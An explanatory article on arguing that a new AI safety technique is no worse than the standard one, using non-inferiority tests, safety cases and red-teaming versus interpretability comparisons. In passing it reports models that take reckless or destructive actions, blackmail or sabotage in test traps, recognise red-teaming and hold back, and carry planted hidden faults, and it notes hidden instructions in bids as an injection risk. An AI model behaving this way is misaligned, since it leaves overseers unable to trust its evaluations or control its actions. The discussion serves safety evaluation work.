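# How to argue that a new AI safety technique is at least as good as the standard one

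## What it means for one safety technique to match another

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use many techniques to keep those models from causing harm. They train a model to behave well, test it before release, and screen the requests it receives afterwards. Some of these have become accepted practice, or standard techniques. A developer who wants to replace a standard technique with a new technique has to show that the change does not make things worse. Drug companies face a similar problem when they introduce a medicine that is easier to take than the existing treatment and roughly as effective. AI researchers have started to borrow methods from clinical trials to deal with the problem.

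A new safety technique might replace a way of testing a model or a way of training it. For example, a developer might offer an interpretability check in place of red-teaming, or train a model on a written constitution instead of human feedback.

### The four techniques

In red-teaming, people or programs send a model prompts to try to draw out harmful output, then score the replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes fixed lists of prompts, such as the 520 in the public benchmark AdvBench, from campaigns in which an expert bases each attempt on the model's last reply. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the scorer judges to have drawn out the unwanted behaviour.

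An interpretability check examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text, using tools that translate them into something a person can read. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared several such tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. According to *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), red-teaming reveals that a model fails without explaining why, while interpretability looks for the mechanism behind the failure. For example, in tests reported in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware, while acting,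 that these actions were transgressive, which a transcript of its behaviour could hardly have established.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, crowdworkers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the more helpful or the more harmless one. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. The method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

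In constitutional training, a model does part of that labelling. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harm for each of two training stages. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose which of two replies better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human judgements of harm in the preference model's training data. The preference model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, along with 182,831 machine-made comparisons on harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues say only that their method "partially replaces" the older one. The constitutions have changed a good deal since. Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the one it published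 in January 2026, and Claude models use that constitution to write training conversations and rank possible replies for their successors.

### What each technique produces

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* sorts technical safeguards by the stage at which they act: development, deployment in a product, and monitoring after release. Sorting them by what they produce is more useful for a comparison, because two techniques can match only in something they both produce.

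A developer who claims that constitutional training is at least as good as human feedback is comparing the behaviour of two finished models, one trained with each method, on a chosen outcome called the endpoint. A common endpoint is the share of harmful requests that each model answers. One endpoint is rarely enough, because an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues point out, completely useless. A claim about harmlessness therefore needs a companion claim about helpfulness.

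Red-teaming, interpretability checks and audits produce evidence about a model but don't change it. They improve safety only when someone acts on the findings by retraining the model or holding it back. To match red-teaming, an interpretability check would have to be as good at separating faulty models from sound ones, which depends on how often it catches real faults and how often it raises false alarms.

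Classifiers and activation probes block or flag requests. A classifier here is a separate model that reads the main model's input or output text, and an activation probe is a much smaller model that reads the main model's activations. A replacement has to stop as many harmful requests as the old filter without blocking more harmless ones.

These categories overlap in practice. A probe can also serve as an audit tool. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train probes to check a model's activations for information about whether it is in a test or in real use. Red-teaming also supplies training data. The constitutional method used 42,496 prompts that people had written while red-teaming earlier models. A developer who gave up red-teaming because an interpretability check offered equally good evidence would lose that source of prompts, and comparing only the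 evidence would not reveal the loss.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

"At least as good" also needs a numerical definition. Suppose a model trained with the standard technique answers 3 percent of harmful requests, and the developer decided before the test to tolerate a rise of up to one percentage point. This tolerance is called the margin, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". The new technique shows superiority if the test rules out, with reasonable confidence, a rate of 3 percent or more. It shows non-inferiority if the test rules out 4 percent or more. Equivalence is stricter than non-inferiority because the test must also rule out a large improvement, here a rate of 2 percent or less.

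Someone who replaces a safety measure usually needs to show non-inferiority, since few people will object if the new measure turns out to be much better. Equivalence is more suitable when the concern is that a change in conditions has shifted a measurement up or down. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested for equivalence after wrapping six models in scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps or share it among several copies. One scaffold, ReAct, lowered the models' pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant but fell within the margin of two points either way that Gringras had registered in advance. If that margin was sensible, the difference may be real and still too small to matter.

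A margin above zero allows for some possible loss, which people accept because the new technique has other advantages. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives the example of oral anticoagulants that spare patients regular monitoring. It adds that when existing treatments already work very well, a trial large enough to prove a further improvement may be impractical. Similarly, in AI, constitutional training needs fewer human labels and saves time, because developers who change the objective don't have to collect new ones. The main argument for interpretability is that it might find faults a model hides when questioned. Rules are another motive, because once a regulator or a company policy names a standard method, anyone who prefers a different one has to argue that it is as good. According to Kaur, regulators have begun to treat published safety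 evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight, so this motive is likely to grow.

The most common mistake in such arguments is to run an ordinary test for a difference, find no significant difference, and conclude that the two techniques are equal. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains the error with a thought experiment about removing patients from a trial. The two groups would be no more alike, but a non-significant result would become more likely because a smaller trial is less able to detect a difference.

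AI safety benchmarks are often too small to detect important differences between techniques. Suppose that one model gives harmful output on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent. Kaur calculates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference. A developer who adopted a technique that doubled the rate of harm could therefore truthfully report no significant change more than three times in four. An 80 percent chance of detection would require about 3,679 prompts for each model, but the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

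Even a well-run comparison shows little if there is little evidence that the standard technique works. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that comparing two experimental therapies does little to advance knowledge when neither has much evidence behind it. This warning applies quite strongly to red-teaming. We can't tell how much a red team's failure to find a fault means without knowing how often the same procedure finds that fault in a model that has it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could be used to measure this rate, but almost none report it.

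### The same score, the same evidence, the same risk

If a new technique meets its margin on a sound endpoint, that does not show that it gives evidence as strong as the standard technique does, or that it leaves the public facing the same risk.

Two red-teaming procedures can have the same success rate against unsafe models but provide different amounts of evidence that a model is safe. In an example with illustrative figures, Kaur imagines two procedures that each succeed against an unsafe model 90 percent of the time. The first also draws out something that counts as harmful from 10 percent of acceptably safe models, and the second from 85 percent. If a model withstands the first procedure, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, while withstanding the second only reduces them to two-thirds. More generally, a developer can learn very little from the failure of a test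 that "succeeds" against nearly every model.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, and the question is whether it misbehaves at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is once in 100 prompts, the result shifts the odds towards the lower one by a factor of nearly 14. If it is once in 10,000, the result shifts them by less than 3 percent. Both figures assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, sufficiently capable models can recognise red-teaming and hold back, in which case a clean result is no longer strong evidence of robustness.

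Two techniques can also get the same score on a test and differ in risk. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of fictional traps in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training on about 85 million tokens (fragments of words) of scenarios that resembled the traps cut the rate to about 1 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement. But the model trained on the advice conversations did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. A developer who tested only on the traps would have called the two methods equivalent and missed this difference.

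Conversely, a score can change when the model has not. Gringras gave the same models the same questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, scores were 19.6 percentage points higher in the open-ended format. The formats also used different scoring methods, and Gringras attributes the gap to measurement. So if a new evaluation technique gives a lower estimate of risk than the old one, it may only be more lenient.

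### Replacing a technique and adding one

Most developers practise defence in depth, running several safeguards at once because each has gaps that the next may cover. A new technique that is added to these safeguards therefore only has to contribute something, but one that replaces a safeguard has to make up for everything the old one caught.

Whether a new safeguard matches the old one depends on how its failures overlap with those of the other layers. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If a new safeguard then replaces one of them and also misses 10 percent, but misses the same attacks as the remaining layer, the share that gets past both rises tenfold, to 10 percent. The new safeguard would still look as good as the old one when tested alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues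 that layers with perfectly correlated failures give no extra protection, and concludes that research should often favour techniques that fail differently over techniques that fail less. By that reasoning, a non-inferiority test on a single technique can miss the most important quantity, which is how strongly its failures correlate with those of the other layers.

*AuditBench* shows that two techniques can have similar overall success rates but find different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden faults in 56 models and had an automated investigator look for them. With ordinary chat access alone, the investigator identified the fault in 35.5 percent of runs. Adding summaries from Petri, a program that holds probing conversations with a model, lowered this slightly to 30.9 percent but changed which faults it found. For models that defer to users who are wrong, its successes rose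 from 17 of 64 runs to 41. For models that withhold information to protect animals, they fell from 60 runs to 37. Adding an interpretability method that steers a model's activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

Because the investigator kept its chat access in all these runs, the experiment measures what a tool adds to questioning the model. It can't show what would happen if an interpretability tool replaced questioning entirely. Current practice doesn't settle that question either. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes interpretability methods as one part of a wider alignment assessment that also investigates the model's behaviour. Constitutional training has come closer to a true replacement, though only a partial one. Kutasov and colleagues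 write that their later constitution-based methods, which work on top of reinforcement learning, are "not a replacement for good RL training".

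## Safety cases that argue from a reference

A developer who replaces one safety technique with another usually has to convince someone else, such as a board of directors, an auditor or a regulator, that the system is still safe enough. Many industries do this with a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

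In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI system passes only if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Nobody can test a language model to that standard directly. It is often easier to argue that a new system is at least as safe as one people already accept.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a widely used form for safety cases, made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree with evidence at the tips.

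For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot won't give a novice useful help with making a weapon. The evidence is that ten specialists spent a month trying to get such help and failed, and the argument is that novices would fail too because specialists are better at this. If the developer replaces the specialists with an interpretability tool that reads the chatbot's activations, the claim stays the same, but the developer needs a new argument, because the old one depends on specialists having tried and failed to get help.

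Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This makes a replacement hard to judge, because nobody has written down what the old evidence was meant to show.

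### Two versions of the comparative argument

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways to argue from a reference. In the first, the developer measures both systems and shows that the new one is no worse on a set of safety dimensions. Their example is an AI system whose misclassification rate is no higher than a human's, at 95 percent confidence. In the second, the developer argues by analogy that the new system is safe because it is similar to one that is safe. Their example is a diagnostic tool that has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and differs only in its interface. European rules for railways and for general-purpose AI models both allow arguments from a reference.

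Both versions need the reference to be safe. A system that is no worse than a dangerous one may also be dangerous.

The "no worse" version also needs the comparison to cover every relevant hazard. A new system can match the old one on everything the developer measured and still be much worse on something the developer overlooked.

The similarity version doesn't measure outcomes, so it depends on a complete list of the differences between X and Y, including differences in how people use the two systems and in who might attack them. The developer has to show that each difference is harmless or that something else compensates for it. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, says developers should justify any difference between the setting that produced the evidence and the setting the claim is about. The same list would also help a developer who makes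 a "no worse" argument, because the differences show where new hazards might come from.

The diagnostic tool shows how one false premise can make the argument fail. Suppose the old interface displayed the model's confidence in each diagnosis, and doctors took a second look whenever it was low. The new interface leaves out the confidence figure. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them reach patients. The reference was safe and the developer listed the only difference, but that difference wasn't harmless. A "no worse" argument that compared only the two models' error rates would also fail, because it would miss the hazard of doctors overlooking errors.

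Engineers made a mistake of this kind with the Ariane 5 rocket. They reused the inertial platform, a navigation component, from Ariane 4, believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding for it than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that this belief was misplaced. The first Ariane 5 exploded less than a minute after launch in 1996.

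### Whether anyone has checked the reference

Lee and colleagues searched four digital libraries, followed citations from a set of seed papers and selected 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. They found that "no worse than" claims frequently rely on a baseline without defining its "assurance status", meaning how well anyone has established that it is safe. Many also lack a numerical threshold for acceptable failure. They didn't count how often this happens. They classified only nine of the 112 studies as explicitly making a comparative argument, so the finding may rest on a fairly small group of papers.

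Even so, the gap is serious, because showing that a system is as safe as the reference establishes that it is safe only if the reference is safe. One of the review's own examples has this weakness. The argument is that a new language model is safe because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. But wide use of those products doesn't establish that they are safe enough, especially for a different purpose.

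The review also found that no more than about a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release. This matters for any reference supported mainly by its good record, because a year without reported failures is weak evidence if nobody was looking for them.

Lee and colleagues applied their method to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. Bids have no definitively correct scores, so the researchers compared the consistency of the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. The average inconsistency was 3.0 percent for human pairs and 2.8 percent for human-AI pairs. They concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

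That conclusion is weaker than it looks. If the percentages are shares of tenders, the two arrangements differ by less than half of one tender. The paper also applies its 5 percent acceptance threshold to the new system's inconsistency rate in one place and to the difference between the two rates in another. If the threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points, the new system could have passed even if the rate had risen from 3 to nearly 8 percent.

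Consistency is also a limited endpoint, because two reviewers can agree on a bad score. The researchers treated the human pair as a suitable reference because procurement policy had already accepted it, but that acceptance isn't evidence of how often human pairs choose the wrong bid. The AI reviewer also introduces a new hazard, because a supplier could hide instructions to the model in the text of a bid, which wouldn't work on a human. Lee and colleagues include security in their definition of risk, but measuring consistency on ordinary tenders wouldn't reveal this problem.

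### Replacing red-teaming, claim by claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows in more detail what happens inside a safety case when a developer replaces one kind of evidence with another. The case is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

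The most important figures in this case come from red-teaming. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-team member tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. An "uplift model" then converts this time into an estimate of risk, on the assumption that many would-be attackers give up if evading the safeguards takes too long. It estimates the harm novices would cause without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The difference must stay below a set threshold.

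Now suppose the developer wants to replace the red team with a tool that reads the assistant's activations on the same harmful requests. The tool reports whether the internal features associated with harm and refusal are active. The table covers the main claims this change might affect.

| Claim in the safety case | Support in the original case | Support after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests are representative of what attackers would ask | Experts' knowledge of the threat | Unchanged, and still necessary, because the tool needs inputs to run on |
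| The tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for those in use | The red team attacks a close copy of the deployed safeguards | Partial, because the tool examines the assistant but not the separate classifiers |
| Red-team members are more capable than novice attackers | The team's skills, resources and incentives | The claim no longer applies |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Red-teaming relies on this claim and can't establish it | Possible new support, if the tool can detect when the model treats a prompt as a test |
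| The uplift model does not understate the current risk | The time that red-team members needed | None, because the tool does not measure time |
| The developer will notice and correct rising risk within a month | Continued red-teaming and payments for jailbreaks | Partial, because the tool can check each new version but does not invent new attacks |

Losing the time measurements is the most serious problem. The uplift model needs them as input, and without them the developer can't establish the top-level claim that risk is below the threshold. A better interpretability tool wouldn't solve this on its own, because the safety case requires an estimate of how much effort an attack takes.

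The developer cannot argue here that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether, because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant without safeguards would give attackers meaningful help. In other cases the tool might support that argument, since Lee and colleagues write that interpretability evidence is well suited to explaining why a model behaves as it does and to showing the limits of what it can do. If the tool could show that the knowledge was missing, nobody would need to know how long the safeguards hold out.

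The interpretability check is most useful for assessing the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evidence from inside the model could show whether it is suppressing behaviour because it has detected a test, so there is good reason to add the check to the red team's work.

The replacement also brings claims that the original case didn't need:

- The tool detects the relevant fault at a known rate when the fault is present.
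- The features it reads help to cause the model's behaviour and don't merely accompany it.
- The tool stays accurate when the model changes. In the example, the developer updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, so someone would have to keep rechecking the tool.
- There is a reliable way to convert the tool's readings into the effort an attacker would need.

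Researchers can test a tool's detection rate on models with planted faults. Converting its readings into effort looks much harder, and the developer would probably need some red-teaming to work out the conversion. There are also few precedents. Lee and colleagues classified 112 studies, of which six explicitly use evidence about a model's internal mechanisms and around 40 use behavioural evidence such as tests and red-teaming.

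### Objections from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think AI developers are using safety cases badly, which would also affect safety cases that argue by comparison. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI systems focus too much on release. They write that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. In their view, AI developers tend to call a system safe because they couldn't find problems with it just before release.

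If this is right, comparing test scores just before release leaves out a lot of what a technique does. Feakins and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on human feedback to make it less likely to help with weapons, adds another safeguard for the remaining risk, and knowingly accepts that the feedback may make the model more sycophantic. Someone who later replaces human feedback with a written constitution would have to revisit all of these decisions, because the new method may leave different risks and the other safeguard may not suit them.

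They also object to how AI safety cases define hazards. Some count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and leave out harms like the psychological effects of sycophancy. If a comparison used the same narrow definition, a new technique could pass it while making everyday harms more common.

Earlier work offers some replies. Clymer and colleagues do have their developer keep red-teaming the assistant after release and restrict access if the risk gets too high. Buhl and colleagues use release as their main example but say that safety cases can also inform decisions during development. Lee and colleagues explain why the analogy with aircraft is limited. Developers discover many of a large model's capabilities after training it, so they can't argue from its design that it is safe, as an engine maker can. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more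 on tests, though this is no reason to ignore what happened during training.

People expect safety cases to work for AI because the method has a long history in nuclear power and aviation, which is itself an argument from a reference. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reasoning fails if AI developers leave out the techniques that made the method useful elsewhere. The reference is also open to doubt. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) strongly favours safety cases, but concedes that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. It adds that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, a danger that a British review highlighted after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006.

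Habli and colleagues also argue that a safety case for a model alone is too narrow. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places claims about the model inside a case for the whole system that uses it. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Recommending a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, would be dangerous if the patient's blood pressure was already high. Two versions of the system could make the same number of errors overall but differ greatly in how often they make this one. The BIG argument also involves weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness, so a new monitoring technique that matched the old one on safety might still be unacceptable if it required the company to store far more user conversations.

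The developer of a general-purpose model will find this advice hard to follow, because the model may end up in thousands of different products. A hospital or a bank could compare the old and new versions of its own system, but it would need to know what the developer had established about the underlying model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, and that developers of the most advanced systems do not currently provide one. Without one, a customer can't check that the reference model is safe, even if they can compare it with a new one.

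### Carrying evidence over from an earlier system

The old version of a system often has a long record of safe operation, while the new version has almost none. Researchers at City, University of London have worked out how much of the old record still counts as evidence for the new version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that people who approve critical systems already rely on such records, under names like "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent".

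Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system, A, and a new system, B, that does the same job in the same environment. Each has an unknown probability of failing when it has to act, for example when a reactor needs an emergency shutdown. The assessor states how confident they are that B's failure probability is no higher than A's. The method then reports the worst result across all the probability distributions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. This way, the assessor doesn't have to describe their beliefs about every possible failure rate, which few people could do honestly.

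Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 percent confident that B is no worse. In the worst case, B fails once in 1,000 demands if the assessor is right and every time if the assessor is wrong. Its expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 percent. If the assessor were certain, it would be 0.1 percent, the same as for A. So before anyone has tested B, even a fairly small doubt that B is no worse than A can add far more to the worst-case estimate than A's known failure rate does.

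A few tests of B can quickly lower its worst-case figure. If the assessor in the example also has a 1 percent doubt about A's failure rate, the figure starts at 11 percent, then falls to 0.5 percent after ten demands without a failure and to roughly 0.1 percent after 1,000. Further demands without a failure don't lower it, because the assessor has given no reason to think that A, and therefore B, might be better than that. If the assessor can also justify a 50 percent belief that A has no faults at all, the figure drops to about 0.004 percent after 10,000 demands.

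Suppose an assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues warn that it is too optimistic, though it seems cautious, for the assessor to treat their beliefs about A's failure rate as beliefs about B and update them as B passes tests. B could be no worse than A and still be just good enough to pass the tests but bad enough to fail later. In one of their examples, B's worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 demands without a failure is about 26 in a million, while this shortcut gives about 9 in a million.

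Old evidence doesn't always reduce the amount of testing, either. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, miles driven by the old version count fully for the new one if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. If the assessor is less than certain, the new version may need far more testing than the old one did. In one example, the new version needs 170 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. The old version needs fewer miles because engineers have independent reasons to trust it, whereas trust in the new one depends on believing that it is an improvement.

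More surprisingly, further evidence that A is safe can reduce confidence in B. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces this to what the assessor means by "no worse". Suppose the assessor means that systems built with the new method are usually at least as safe as systems built with the old one. If A then operates for an extremely long time without failing, it may be one of the rare old systems that are safer than their replacements.

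The problem disappears if the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A does not depend on how safe A turns out to be. The researchers call this unconditional improvement. Their main example is adding an independent monitor that can step in when the old system fails. B then fails only where A would have failed, unless the monitor itself introduces a fault. A plug-in replacement, built to the same requirements by a better method, may not qualify.

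In AI, adding a separate filter to an unchanged model looks like an unconditional improvement, so the model's earlier record remains useful. Retraining the model on a constitution instead of human feedback looks much more like a plug-in replacement.

Even with an unconditional improvement, A's record alone can guarantee only limited confidence in B. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident in the improvement and wants to show that B fails less than once in 1,000 demands. However long A has run without failing, the guaranteed confidence in B can't exceed 90 percent before B's own tests begin. If the assessor's standard for a very good system is one failure in 10,000 demands, the formula in the 2022 paper gives about 96 percent confidence after B handles 1,000 demands without failing.

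*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) roughly estimates how much old evidence counts when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. In its numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. The researchers assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. They leave the harder problem of changes to the car's own software for future work, and a change of safety technique is closer to that problem.

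Some evidence doesn't carry over at all. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) discusses the procedure that decides whether a system has passed each test. If the requirements have changed since the last version, the procedure's past accuracy is no evidence of how well it applies the new ones. A developer who rewrites its rules on harmful content while changing its training method therefore has to recheck its automated graders on the new rules.

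These formulas are hard to apply to language models for two more reasons. First, they assume that test demands are independent and representative of real use, but someone who finds a working jailbreak can repeat it and share it. Second, the results depend heavily on how confident one is that the new system is no worse than the old one. That confidence is hard to quantify, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had put a number on it. They explain that a good test result for the new component is not enough to supply the number. A component can meet its specification more reliably than its predecessor and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

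## Statistical tests for "no worse than"

A comparative argument needs a direct test of the new technique against the standard one, but an ordinary test for a difference is unsuitable. Medical statisticians developed a more suitable one for drug trials, the non-inferiority test, and most of it works for AI safeguards with little change. The hard parts are choosing the margin, which is how much worse the new technique can be and still pass, and making sure the test could have detected a loss.

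### The hypotheses and the interval rule

Take the attack success rate as the endpoint. If p_new is the rate under the new technique and p_std is the rate under the standard one, the loss is L = p_new − p_std. With a margin M, the two hypotheses are:

- H₀: L ≥ M (the new technique is worse by at least the margin)
- H₁: L < M (the new technique is worse by less than the margin, or not worse at all)

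The developer must presume that H₀ is true until the data contradict it. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), a guide for medical researchers, points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which researchers start by presuming no difference. A small sample is therefore a problem for the developer, because H₀ stands if there is too little data to reject it.

The US Food and Drug Administration gives the decision rule in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), its guidance for drug companies. The researcher calculates a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the loss and declares non-inferiority if the upper end is below M. Only the upper end matters, so a technique that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. For two separate groups of n independent trials each, the usual approximate interval is:

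L ± 1.96 × √[ p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_std(1 − p_std)/n ]

A claim of equivalence has to pass one such test in each direction, a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods using a margin of two points of accuracy, runs each test at the 5 percent level. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent interval to lie between −M and +M. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and requires the 95 percent interval to lie within those limits.

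The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result would pass if the margin could be widened afterwards. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of picking a round number. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support, and *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) works out when claims based on such margins are statistically valid. Reporting the tightest margin is a good way to present a result, but whoever approves a replacement must still decide how much loss is tolerable, preferably before knowing which margin would let the new technique pass.

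### How much loss to allow

The FDA distinguishes two margins for how much less effective a new drug can be than the standard treatment. M1 is the standard treatment's whole effect compared with a placebo, which researchers estimate from earlier trials. If the new drug is less effective than the standard treatment by less than M1, it is still better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept. It is a matter of clinical judgement, but it can't be greater than M1.

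The agency's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used the cautious figure of 2.1 as M1. It then let a new drug lose at most half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate, and the FDA approved reteplase.

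M1 is easy to inflate, because whoever estimates it chooses which earlier trials to count. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) describes a lung cancer trial that compared a new drug, pemetrexed, with docetaxel. The sponsor based its estimate of docetaxel's effect on a single favourable comparison and left out five-sixths of the patients in the relevant earlier trials. Differences in dose were one argument for doing so, but the sponsor already knew which choice would make docetaxel look best. An AI developer could do the same by estimating the standard safeguard's effect only from the attacks it stops most reliably.

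Regulators differ on whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA says they may, if the company has shown that the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. The EMA says a company can't use assumed advantages to widen the margin when it plans the trial. The company should test for them separately, and regulators can then weigh them against any loss. The European approach seems better for AI safeguards. Savings on human labels may be a good reason to accept a small rise in risk, but a wider margin would hide that trade-off inside a statistical test.

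### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of harmful requests succeed against a model without a safeguard and 5 percent succeed with the standard technique. The standard technique's effect is then 55 percentage points. To allow for uncertainty, the developer sets M1 at a cautious 50 points. It also decides that a new technique must keep 95 percent of that effect, so M2 is 5 percent of 50, or 2.5 points.

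The new technique lets 5.5 percent of harmful requests through. With 1,000 independent trials per group, the upper end of the interval is about 2.45 percentage points, and the new technique just passes. With the same rates but only 500 trials per group, the upper end is about 3.3 points, and the new technique fails. The table shows two other possible results.

| Rate with the new technique | Rate with the standard technique | Trials per arm | 95 percent interval for the loss, in points | Result with a margin of 2.5 points |
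|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5% | 1,000 | −1.45 to 2.45 | Non-inferior |
| 5.5% | 5% | 500 | −2.3 to 3.3 | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 3% | 5% | 1,000 | −3.7 to −0.3 | Superior, so also non-inferior, but not shown to be equivalent |
| 6.5% | 5% | 10,000 | 0.9 to 2.1 | Non-inferior, but measurably worse |

The pass in the first row was partly luck. If the new technique's true rate is 5.5 percent, it will pass a test with 1,000 trials per arm only about half the time. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 2,600 trials per arm. The same 90 percent chance takes about 1,600 if the two techniques are truly equal, and about 740 if the new one is one percentage point better. Fleming likewise observes that an antibiotic trial with a strict margin doesn't have to be huge if the new drug is even slightly better.

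The choice of interval also matters near the margin. With 800 trials per arm and the same rates as in the first row, the 95 percent interval reaches 2.7 points and the 90 percent interval 2.3. A developer who followed the two rules in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* would find that the techniques were equivalent but fail to show that the new one was non-inferior, even though equivalence is supposed to be the stronger claim. Readers of an equivalence claim should therefore check which interval it uses.

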